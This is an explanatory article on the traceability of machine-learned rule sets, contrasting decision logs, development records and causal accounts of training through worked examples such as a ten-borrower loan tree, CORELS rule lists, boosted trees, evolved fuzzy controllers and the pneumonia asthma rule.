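# Traceability of machine-learned rule sets: what records of decisions show, and what they leave unknown about training

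## What is a learned rule set, and what is recorded when it decides?

A learned rule set is decision logic that an algorithm derived from data. Lenders use such logic to score loan applications, and hospitals use it to flag patients who may deteriorate. Traceability means being able to follow a decision back to whatever produced it. A log can record the input, the rule that applied and the output, so an organisation that keeps one can answer most questions about what its system did. But it can't tell from the log why training produced that rule rather than a slightly different one that would have decided the other way, because training ended before the log began.

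### Written rules and learned rules

A *feature* is a recorded property of a case, such as an applicant's income. A *label* is the known outcome of a past case, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The *training set* is the past cases, with their features and labels, that the algorithm learns from. A *rule* joins a condition to an output, as in "if income is 26 or less, refuse", and the number in the condition is its *threshold*.

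A decision tree arranges such rules as successive questions. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide to trees in a free and widely used Python library, shows one learned from measurements of iris flowers. A petal up to 0.80 centimetres wide puts the flower in class 0, a petal wider than 1.75 centimetres puts it in class 2, and any width in between puts it in class 1. The software computed both cutoffs from the flowers it was trained on.

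Suppose instead that a credit manager writes a rule by hand to refuse anyone who earns under 25,000. The manager had a reason before writing the rule. It may have been a bad one, but an investigator can ask for it or look for the minutes of the meeting. Software engineers rely on such reasons when they talk about traceability. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) quotes one of their definitions, the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The 0.80 in the iris tree came from a calculation rather than a reason someone held, so explaining it requires finding out what made the calculation produce that value.

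Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, likewise contrast AI applications, which mostly learn their behaviour from large volumes of data, with conventional software, which follows fixed programmed rules. People still decide which features to collect, what counts as a default, which algorithm to run and when it should stop. Besides trees, algorithms can learn ordered rule lists, ensembles of trees and fuzzy rule bases. Neural networks hold their logic in numerical weights, with no written rules.

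### Three meanings of traceability

Writers on the subject use "traceability" to refer to a decision log, a development record or a causal account of training. It helps to distinguish the three.

A *decision log* records the input, the model version, the rules that fired (if anyone can list them), the output and the time of one decision. With a good log, an investigator can trace an output back to its input and the rules applied, which is output-level traceability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, uses "traceability" in roughly this sense, to mean whether people can reconstruct and understand a system's decisions.

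A *development record* documents the training history, meaning everything that produced the rules: data, labels, objective, code, settings, random seeds and human choices. Colantonio's handbook entry *Traceability* describes a single principle with "two souls", tracking where data, processes and artefacts came from during development and monitoring the model once it is in use. Colantonio adds that model development involves trial and error that teams often document poorly, which can make it hard to reconstruct why a model behaves as it does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) groups logs and development records under one heading, the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

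A *causal account of training* explains which parts of the training history made the rules what they are, and what would have changed them. Kroll, who compared how policy documents around the world phrase the principle of traceability, sets a similar standard in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Under that standard, traceability has to cover how a system came to be, and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. A development record is only evidence for such an account. Even if it contains all the training data and code, readers may still be unable to tell which parts mattered.

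### Ten loan applicants

A very small case shows the difference. A bank has ten past borrowers and one feature, income in thousands.

| Income | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | defaulted | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid |

The bank wants a tree with a single test, whether income is at or below some cut-off. Five borrowers defaulted and five repaid, and income separates the two groups except for the pair at 28 and 32.

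To choose the cut-off, the software needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is *Gini impurity*. If p_k is the share of the group with outcome k, then

H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

which is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, have different outcomes. With two outcomes it comes to 2p(1 − p). A group in which everybody defaulted has impurity 0, and an even split has 0.5, the maximum. A cut-off makes two groups, so the software weights each group's impurity by its share of the cases and adds them:

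G = (n_left / n) × H_left + (n_right / n) × H_right

It then looks for the cut-off with the lowest G.

With a threshold of 26, the four people at or below it all defaulted, so their impurity is 0. Of the six above it, one defaulted and five repaid, so their impurity is 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.278. Weighting each group by its share of the ten people gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167. With a threshold of 34, five of the six people at or below it defaulted, so their impurity is also 0.278, and the four above it all repaid, so theirs is 0. The weighted impurity is 0.6 × 0.278 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.167, the same as for 26. The full list of candidates is short enough to print. An error here is a past borrower whose outcome differs from that of the majority in the same group.

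| Cut-off | At or below: defaulted / repaid | Above: defaulted / repaid | Weighted impurity | Errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| 18 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 22 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 5 | 0.286 | 2 |
| **26** | 4 / 0 | 1 / 5 | **0.167** | **1** |
| 30 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 0.320 | 2 |
| **34** | 5 / 1 | 0 / 4 | **0.167** | **1** |
| 38 | 5 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 0.286 | 2 |
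| 42 | 5 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 46 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0.444 | 4 |

So 26 and 34 tie on impurity and on the number of errors, but the errors differ. A bank that used 26 would have lent to the person on 32, who defaulted, while a bank that used 34 would have turned away the person on 28, who repaid. A lender would normally care about the difference, since a bad loan costs it the principal and a missed good one costs it the interest, but the Gini formula gives the two mistakes equal weight.

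Scikit-learn breaks the tie with one comparison in its source code. Debian's *_splitter.pyx*, the operating system's copy of the library's search routine, sorts the values of a feature, tries each gap from low to high, and replaces the best cut-off so far only when the new one scores strictly better. It reaches 26 first and keeps it because 34 scores the same. If the comparison also accepted equal scores, the same ten borrowers would have produced a cut-off of 34.

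The routine also sets each cut-off by convention, halfway between neighbouring values. Any number from 24 up to just under 28 would sort the ten borrowers the same way as 26 does. The decision for an applicant on 25 or 27 therefore depends on the halfway rule, just as the decision for an applicant on 30 depends on the tie-break.

When the data has more than one feature, chance can also affect which rule is learned. OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning datasets and experiments, reproduces the library's own description of its random seed, the number that makes a rerun repeat the same "random" choices. The software shuffles the order of the features at every split, and when several splits improve the score equally, it picks one at random unless the user has fixed the seed. If the bank also recorded years at current address, and some cut-off on that column scored 0.167 as well, the seed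 could determine whether the rule used income or years at address. In *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, a message to the library's mailing list, Raschka (2018) reported that results were not deterministic because the seed is unset by default. Raschka asked the list what the seed was for and guessed that it was used to break ties.

### The log of one decision

A new applicant has an income of 30. Here is the log entry under the tree the software built, beside the entry the bank would have had under the other cut-off. The layout loosely follows a draft standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC, 2025), but adds the rule and the model version.

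| Field | Cut-off 26 | Cut-off 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01T10:14:07Z | 2026-12-01T10:14:07Z |
| Source | loan-tree, version 1.0 | loan-tree, version 1.0 |
| Event | inference | inference |
| Input | income = 30 | income = 30 |
| Rule fired | income > 26 | income ≤ 34 |
| Estimated chance of repayment | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Output | approve | refuse |

Every field in the left-hand column is correct, and the entry includes everything that happened at 10:14. An auditor can repeat the decision by hand, since 30 is more than 26 and the result is therefore to approve. But the entry doesn't record the tie. The 0.83 may also mislead, because it looks like a measure of how sure the bank should be. It is only the share of past borrowers in that group who repaid, five out of six, and a tree with an equally good record gives the same person 0.17.

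The logging software did nothing wrong here. It records events as the system runs, and the tie arose during training, perhaps months earlier.

The limit of one question also affected the decision, and it isn't in the log either. Without it, the software would have kept splitting until each group was pure, ending with cut-offs at 26, 30 and 34 whichever it made first. The newcomer would then have been in the same group as the borrower on 28 and eligible for the loan.

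### What a logging specification requires

Under ISO/IEC's draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, a severity indicator, and a payload such as input features or output values. Logs in general can also contain snapshots of the system's state, error messages and notes by human reviewers. The draft also has a clause on logging model development for audit purposes, so it does not limit logging to live decisions.

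The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues covers more of the model's internal computation. It calls for storing inputs and outputs and, where a model does not always give the same result and the application needs reproducibility, the intermediate values too. In the loan tree, the only intermediate value is the result of a single comparison. A neural network can have millions, so the catalogue lets developers consider whether saving system states such as random seeds would be enough to regenerate them. An investigator can use the seeds that were in use when the model produced an output to replay that output. A seed that settled a tie between income and years at current address belongs to the training run, so nobody would find it by replaying decisions.

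Even a recorded model version may not identify the model, because people can change the model and keep the label "Version 1.0". A digest, a short code computed from the contents of a file, changes whenever the contents do. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that teams use to release or run software and AI systems. None records by default a digest of the full configuration that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including model version, instructions, tools and runtime settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms built for serving models and agents give version numbers by default, but behind pointers that someone can later move. In the system that prompted the survey, the release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row while every digest was right. If somebody rebuilt the bank's tree with a different tie-break and kept the label, two applicants on 30 could get opposite answers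 from trees recorded as the same model.

An input such as an income of 30 may come from a payslip, a data broker or another model's estimate. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation or component to another. They propose recording whole chains of inputs, decisions and effects, at design time as well as at run time.

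The design-time material would expose the tie. The Fraunhofer catalogue calls for some of it outside its rules on decision logs: an archive showing which data trained the version in use, stored model parameters, and the exact versions of software packages. Given the ten rows, the library version and the one-question limit, an investigator can score the nine cut-offs by hand, find the tie, and read in the source code why 26 won. She can also test what would have changed the result. Without the borrower on 28, a cut-off of 34 sorts the remaining nine with no errors, and the bank refuses the newcomer. This amounts to a causal account of training, and it takes perhaps a quarter of an hour for a training set of ten rows and a search of nine steps.

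## How do learning methods produce rules, and what trace does each leave?

The loan tree has only one test, so a patient reader can retrace all of its training. Most rule sets in use result from thousands or millions of comparisons. How much of their training an investigator can retrace depends on the learning method and on what people saved while it ran.

### Greedy trees

To grow a larger tree, the software repeats the loan tree's search inside each group it has just made, until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. Computer scientists call this search *greedy* because it takes whichever split looks best now, without checking which later splits that choice makes possible. After growing the tree, some programs prune branches that add little.

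Suppose a pump fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. A warning light correctly indicates whether the pump fails in six of the eight recorded cases.

| Valve A | Valve B | Warning light | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | off | ran |
| shut | shut | off | ran |
| shut | open | on | failed |
| shut | open | on | failed |
| open | shut | on | failed |
| open | shut | off | failed |
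| open | open | off | ran |
| open | open | on | ran |

An engineer limits the tree to two levels of splits. Splitting on either valve A or valve B leaves two failures and two normal runs in each group, so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on the light divides each group three to one and lowers the impurity to 0.375, so the software splits on the light first. Valve A is then the best remaining split on both sides, and the finished tree misclassifies two of the eight cases, whereas a tree that split on valve A and then valve B would classify all eight correctly.

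The finished tree mentions the light and valve A but omits valve B, which is half the real cause. A log of rejected splits would be of limited help, since it would show only that valve B scored 0.5 at the top, the same as no split, and was rejected in favor of valve A further down. An investigator would have to run a different search to learn that the two valves together account for every failure.

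Some software keeps a few of the rejected splits. R Documentation's *Control for Rpart Fits* describes a setting in rpart, a tree package for the R language, that retains four competing splits by default so that users can see which variable came second or third. The package's sample output, in the R Project's *rpart Ex.Rout*, shows roughly what a well-documented tree contains. For a tree that predicts fuel economy from a car's weight, it lists the number of cars at the top (60), the weight cut-off (2,567.5), the number of cars on either side (45 and 15), and the size of the improvement.

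Each split also depends on the ones above it, because those determine which cases reach it. A change near the top therefore alters everything below, and according to scikit-learn, small variations in the data might produce a completely different tree. A tie between features can have the same effect, because the random seed determines which feature is used, as Guillaume Lemaître confirmed in reply to Raschka.

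Programmers accept the drawbacks of greedy search because it is fast. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal trees on average, and as much as ten points less accurate on some datasets.

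### Rule lists and trees with a proof

Other programs search every rule set they can build and prove that none beats the one they return. The best-known is CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It produces a rule list, in which the first rule that matches a case determines the prediction. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no for everyone else.

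CORELS starts from a fixed stock of conditions. For the Florida data, software combined 13 yes-or-no features into about 122 conditions of one or two clauses each. That is enough for 1,771,440 different lists of three rules. CORELS gives each list a score, and lower is better:

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty λ keeps lists short. With λ set to 0.005, as it is here, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than half a percent of the training cases.

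The search is manageable because rules added at the end of a list can't undo mistakes made by earlier rules. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.350, and CORELS examines a partial list whose two rules already misclassify 34.5 per cent of the cases. However that list continues, it will score at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can drop it and every longer list that begins with it. When no partial list is left in the queue, the completed search proves that the best list found is optimal.

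If a defendant's lawyer asks why the court uses this list, an expert can reply that no list built from these conditions scores better on these records. A greedy tree comes with no such guarantee. Anyone with the data can confirm the reply by repeating the search, but the result depends on everything that went into the search. The label in the Florida data is a new charge, and charges depend on where police patrol and what prosecutors pursue as well as on what people do. Black defendants in the data had 4.4 past crimes on average and white defendants 2.6. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this difference, along with age, may explain why their lists wrongly flag black defendants more often. The certificate would be equally valid if half of those past crimes were recording errors, because the search takes the records as given.

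The rule list also depends on which columns somebody chose to include. On New York police records of people stopped and searched for weapons, CORELS produces different optimal lists with and without location data, even with the same penalty. With location data, the list predicts a weapon if the officer cited a suspicious object or made the stop on transit authority property. Without it, the list predicts a weapon if the officer cited a suspicious object or made the stop indoors.

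Even with the proof, two lists can tie for the best score. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order in which CORELS explores the lists affects its speed but not the best score it reaches. The order can still decide which of two tied lists CORELS returns, because it replaces its current best list only when a new one does strictly better, the same convention that settled the loan tree's cut-off. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to return every list that comes close to the best. CORELS itself deletes rejected lists from memory as it runs, so a user who wants to see the runners-up has to save them or run the search again.

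Newer programs apply the same approach to whole trees, and the scope of their guarantees varies. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) speed up an existing exact method by up to 121 times by merging duplicate records. To handle more features, their program searches within a small set of candidate features, which it chooses by a rule of thumb and keeps revising. Each tree it certifies is optimal for the candidates in the set at that moment. Two more exact methods appeared in autumn 2026, in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) and *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026).

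SPLIT, Babbar and colleagues' method, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily below, where they found that greedy choices do little harm. It runs more than a hundred times faster than earlier optimal methods. On the pump records, it would try each possible first question, complete the tree greedily, and find that starting with a valve removes every error. In their experiments, SPLIT takes its possible thresholds from an ensemble of trees trained beforehand. A threshold in the final tree may therefore come from a model that the user never sees, so a development record that omits the ensemble is incomplete.

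### Boosted trees

Boosting builds many small trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. Each new tree learns to predict the errors that the earlier ones left. If F is the running prediction and h the new tree, then at round m

F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η × h_m(x)

where η, the learning rate, scales down each tree's contribution. With numerical predictions and squared error, h_m is a tree fitted to the differences between the true values and F_(m−1).

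This example uses four hospital patients, trees with a single question each, and η set to 1 for simplicity. The first guess for every patient is the average stay, six days.

| Age | Actual stay | First guess | Error left | After tree 1 | Error left | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 3 | +1 | 3.33 |
| 70 | 9 | 6 | +3 | 9 | 0 | 9.33 |
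| 80 | 9 | 6 | +3 | 9 | 0 | 9.33 |

Tree 1 splits at age 60, subtracting three days below it and adding three above. Tree 2 fits the remaining errors. It splits at 40, subtracting one day for anyone younger and adding a third of a day for everyone else. Tree 2 is a correction to tree 1, but anyone who read it alone would conclude that patients over 40 stay slightly longer. It makes the two correct predictions slightly wrong because that lowers the total squared error. If tree 1 had split elsewhere, tree 2 would have been different.

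Real models use hundreds of trees and a much smaller η. The city of Rotterdam used boosted trees to choose welfare recipients for investigation. A decision log for such a model can list the branch that applied in every tree and its contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Such a log makes the output fully traceable, even though few of the listed rules mean anything on their own. The training software could also save the errors it passed to each tree. Most finished models contain only the trees, but an investigator who has the training data can recompute the errors round by round.

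### Evolved rules

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random rule sets and gives each one a score, called its *fitness*, for how well it performs the task. It then breeds the next generation from the fitter rule sets by *crossover*, which combines parts of two parents, and *mutation*, which makes a random change. The algorithm repeats this scoring and breeding for many generations.

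The EVOTER system (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) evolves if-then rules whose conditions can compare a feature with a number or with another feature. At each crossover, it picks one of three methods at random: joining the top of one parent's list to the bottom of the other's, mixing rules from both, or merging the conditions of two rules that recommend the same action. Mutation can alter a condition, an action or the order of the rules, and EVOTER rejects any change that would make a rule contradict itself.

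An engineer could log all of this in a small file. For a diabetes task, EVOTER evolved 100 rule sets per generation for 40 generations, about 4,000 in all, and the log would need only their parents, mutations and scores. It might show that a condition on age first appeared in generation 12 and that the rule sets that inherited it scored well. But the algorithm scores whole rule sets, so a useless condition can spread because it is in the same set as a useful one. One set evolved for a heart-failure task had 47 rules, including the default, and 29 remained after the researchers removed those that had never applied to any patient. Shahrzad and colleagues think such redundancy is common because it protects a rule set from damage by later mutation and crossover. If they are right, some conditions survive for reasons unrelated to patients. To find out whether a condition helps, someone has to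 delete it and score the set again.

Fitness scores can also mislead when they come from a learned model. A neural network scored the diabetes rules by predicting how patients would fare under the recommended treatments, which no patient took. The network was trained on about 66,000 hospital records and was right about 80 per cent of the time. It predicted that the best rule set would send patients home without readmission 99 per cent of the time. In the real records, 78 per cent of patients went home and 60 per cent avoided readmission. Part of that gap may come from rules that exploit the network's mistakes, which a log of ancestry would record as high fitness. Scoring by a learned model does not always distort the result. When EVOTER learned to balance a pole on a cart, it evolved nearly the same rules with a predictor as with the simulator itself.

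*Genetic fuzzy trees* apply evolution to fuzzy rules. In fuzzy logic, a condition such as "few missiles left" can be partly true. A *membership function* sets the degree of truth for each number of missiles, and the software blends the outputs of all the rules that partly apply. A single rule base covering every combination of inputs would be enormous, so engineers divide the problem among several small, connected rule bases.

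*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) uses this method to control four simulated combat drones. The controller is a string of 448 digits, of which 411 set the outputs of rules and 37 shift the edges of membership functions. To define success, the researchers awarded 2 points for destroying an enemy missile by laser, none for destroying it with one of the squadron's own missiles, and 100 for completing a mission, and they deducted 40 for losing an aircraft. These points explain why a drone would favor its laser, but the 448 digits don't include them.

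Training ran for 80 generations and took about 30 hours on one computer. The algorithm discarded every parent after each generation but copied strings that scored within 5 per cent of the best to a separate bank. Weapons in the simulation worked 90 per cent of the time, so a poor controller could score well by luck. Ernest and colleagues therefore ran each of the 44 banked strings another 40 times and chose the one with the highest average, 2,073 points, which came from generation 53. The highest single score in training, 2,358, came from generation 67. An investigator with only the evolutionary log would probably pick the wrong string as the winner, because the final choice was based on runs made after training.

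### Readable rules and known origins

Thales, a defence and technology company, sells a toolkit for making genetic fuzzy trees. Its product page, *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI toolkit for critical decisions*, claims that people can fully understand, trust and formally verify the results. The method came from Nick Ernest's doctoral research. In a 2022 Thales article, *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making*, he calls the systems "entirely transparent" and says that every decision breaks down into a logical reasoning path. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they concern how the rules reach a decision, which is output-level traceability. Someone could follow that path through the drone controller without learning anything about the points table or the string bank.

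*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) describes work with the toolkit in more detail and more cautiously, noting that fuzzy logic does not by itself make a system explainable. The researchers used expert knowledge to design the structure of a controller for the video game StarCraft 2, then trained it with a genetic algorithm. Verification software searched for situations where the controller would break one of four safety requirements, and the researchers corrected the violations it found. This checking is valuable because it can prove that a requirement holds for every possible input. But the finished controller combines expert design, evolution and later repairs, and only a record of changes would show which of these each part came from.

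Even readable rules can be mistranslated. Shahrzad and colleagues asked an expert to put EVOTER's diabetes rules into plain English. One rule prescribes glyburide if the indicator for ages 60 to 70 is at least 1.2 times the indicator for ages 10 to 20. Each indicator is 1 for patients in the age band and 0 for everyone else. The test holds for a patient of 65 (1 ≥ 0), fails for a patient of 15 (0 ≥ 1.2), and holds for patients in neither band (0 ≥ 0). So the rule covers everyone except patients aged 10 to 20, but the published translation is "any age except 60 to 70".

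The translation of the insulin rule has a similar problem. The rule's last condition fails only for Hispanic patients who did not come through the emergency room, but the translation mentions only emergency admission. The paper presents this rule as evidence that evolved rules make racial bias easy to see.

EVOTER's rules are short, though the difference from an ordinary decision tree may be smaller than reported. On a task of recognising activities from phone sensors, Shahrzad and colleagues count 35 conditions for EVOTER and 262,143 decision points for a tree of equal accuracy. But they trained on about 7,200 cases, which a tree can't usefully split more than 7,199 times. The reported 262,143 is the number of decision points in a completely filled tree of eighteen levels.

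### Rules extracted from a neural network

An analyst can train written rules to imitate a neural network. The usual procedure is to feed the network many inputs, record its outputs, and give the pairs to a tree or rule-list algorithm as if the outputs were true labels. The analyst then measures *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs on which rules and network give the same output) / (number of inputs tested)

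Fidelity measures how often extracted rules agree with the network, whereas accuracy compares outputs with what really happened. Rules that reproduce all of a network's outputs, including its mistakes, have perfect fidelity. Suppose the rules extracted from a lender's network agree with it on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, a fidelity of 95 per cent. For the other 500, the rules explain a decision that the network did not make. Even for the 9,500, the rules may use different information to reach the same decision, for instance income where the network relied on postcode. The fidelity figure also depends on which applications the analyst tested.

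An analyst has some freedom in choosing which rules to present. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on the risk of rationalising a model's behaviour after the fact, describes how to generate many good rule lists with CORELS. The program finds the best list, removes one of that list's conditions from the set of available conditions, searches again, and repeats. A company that wanted to avoid mentioning postcode could search the results for a high-fidelity list that leaves it out.

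The history of extracted rules is easy to record, since it consists of the inputs, the network's answers and the extraction algorithm. If an applicant asks why the cut-off is 26, the record can trace it to the network's answers, but explaining those answers would require examining the network's own training, which the extraction doesn't do. Shahrzad and colleagues suggest building rule-set "twins" of existing black-box models and deploying a twin in place of the original when it performs well enough. The rules would then make the decisions themselves, and a log of the rules used would be accurate, but their behaviour would still come from a network that nobody has explained.

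| Method | Record an engineer could keep | What is lost from the finished rules |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | Every split scored at every node, the data and the random seed | Rejected splits, ties, and combinations of features that the search never tried |
| Certified optimal list or tree | The certificate, the stock of conditions, the penalty and near-optimal alternatives | Why people chose those conditions and labels, and whether the data were sound |
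| Boosted trees | The errors passed to each tree and any random sampling | The errors each tree was correcting, without which it has little meaning |
| Evolved rules | Parents, mutations, fitness scores and the final selection | What the score rewarded, and whether a condition helped or merely survived |
| Rules extracted from a network | The inputs, the network's answers and the fidelity | Why the network gave those answers |

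## Why can the training history not be read from the rules or their outputs?

An investigator who arrives after training often has none of the records described above, only the finished rules or their outputs. If she has only the outputs, she must first infer the rules from them, and then the training history from the rules. At each step, several answers can fit equally well. Two medical cases show how much investigators needed to know beyond the rules.

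### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

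Anyone could read the rule and see that it was odd, but the explanation had to come from people who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers asked the doctors at their next project meeting. The doctors said that the pattern was probably true. Asthmatics probably went to intensive care, and they probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and sought help faster. The rule is the same under either explanation.

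The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks had surely found it too, and they might have learned others that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original data sets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died. No feature records whether a patient went to intensive care, so the data could not have confirmed the doctors' explanation. The researchers trained an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution to the risk from each feature and from a few pairs of features, then adds them up. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate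 than the alternatives they tried, and it found the asthma pattern again.

In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but would want to investigate before removing either pattern. The graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because of how the rates were recorded. The data contain no patient with a recorded rate in that range, and for 91 per cent of patients the entry is 0, apparently the code for a rate that was normal or not measured. Caruana and colleagues discovered this by looking at the data, since the graph alone would suggest that heart rate makes no difference in that range.

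Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what people use it for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to keep it, because asthmatics did die less often under the care they received. The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Cost in place of illness

The asthma rule reflected something doctors did before anyone collected the data. Developers can cause a similar problem when they choose the label. Many American health systems use a commercial algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, black patients had an average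 of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If equal scores had meant equal illness, black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7 per cent.

The developer had left race out of the features. The problem came from the label, because the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs and the health systems treated its predictions as a measure of need. Its cost predictions showed little racial bias. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

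Obermeyer and colleagues could establish this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, its label and the patients' later health. They write that researchers without the training data, objective and method "can only guess" at the mechanism behind such a disparity. An outsider with the scores and the medical records would have found the same gap, but she might equally have attributed it to the cost label, to diagnoses missing from black patients' insurance claims, or to some feature that stands in for race. Billing data would have given her a strong hint that the label was cost, since the scores track costs closely.

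The researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels to measure how much the label mattered. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1 per cent were black when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is part of a causal account of training, because it identifies a choice that would have changed the result. The new models learned from one hospital's patients, so the experiment can't show exactly how the commercial product would have changed. The manufacturer repeated the bias analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the finding, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

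It is less clear why black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data can't separate these possible causes. Even a perfect record of the algorithm's training would go back only as far as the insurance claims, so it wouldn't explain the difference in cost.

### From outputs to rules

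Suppose an investigator has the loan tree's past decisions but not the tree. The bank refused every applicant with an income of 24 or less and approved every applicant with an income of 28 or more. Any cut-off from 24 up to just under 28 fits these decisions, and so does a rule about years at current address, if it divides the applicants in the same way. If the bank lets her submit made-up applications, she can find the cut-off by testing a few well-chosen incomes. But each yes-or-no feature the bank adds doubles the number of possible applicants, and with 20 such features there are more than a million.

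Rules that fit equally well on past cases can still disagree about new ones. Statisticians call a collection of nearly equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, define it for decision trees by giving each tree a score, where lower is better:

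score = (training cases misclassified) + γ × (number of final groups)

The penalty γ discourages large trees. The Rashomon set then contains every tree, up to some maximum depth, with

score ≤ (1 + ε) × (best score)

where ε is how much worse than the best a tree may be.

For the ten borrowers, with trees of at most one question and γ = 1, the best trees make one error and have two groups, so they score 3. If ε is a third, the set includes every tree that scores 4 or less, which allows five cut-offs: 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38. All five lead to refusal for an applicant on 20 and approval for an applicant on 45. For the newcomer on 30, two lead to approval and three to refusal. Researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where models that perform almost equally well produce different predictions for the same person.

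Real data sets allow more candidate trees. With 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. In practice, the data rule out nearly all candidates. Heile and colleagues cite earlier work in which even large Rashomon sets, which allowed 5 per cent extra error, made up around 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the models considered. The remaining models can still be too numerous for a person to read.

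Multiplicity is hard to avoid. *VAR* (2025), a paper on a tool for visualising Rashomon sets, summarises theoretical work finding that noisy data leads to large sets and that any finite amount of data leaves several models nobody can tell apart on merit. More borrowers with incomes between 24 and 36 would probably break the tie between 26 and 34, but other cut-offs would then score almost as well. Even when one model is best, many others may come close, as *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) points out. A CORELS certificate therefore doesn't show whether a thousand other lists came within one error of the best.

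An investigator might try to find the alternatives by retraining several times on random resamples of the data. Heile and colleagues report that two earlier teams tried this and missed many members of the set, so a handful of reruns that agree is weak evidence that the data determined the result. Their own program, PRAXIS, finds nearly all of the set in a fraction of the time and memory needed before. They suggest that users browse the set and pick the tree they like best, perhaps the fairest or the one that best matches expert knowledge. A bank that follows this advice has a good reason for its tree, but that reason is someone's preference among near-equal trees, and no analysis of the tree or the data will recover it if nobody writes it down.

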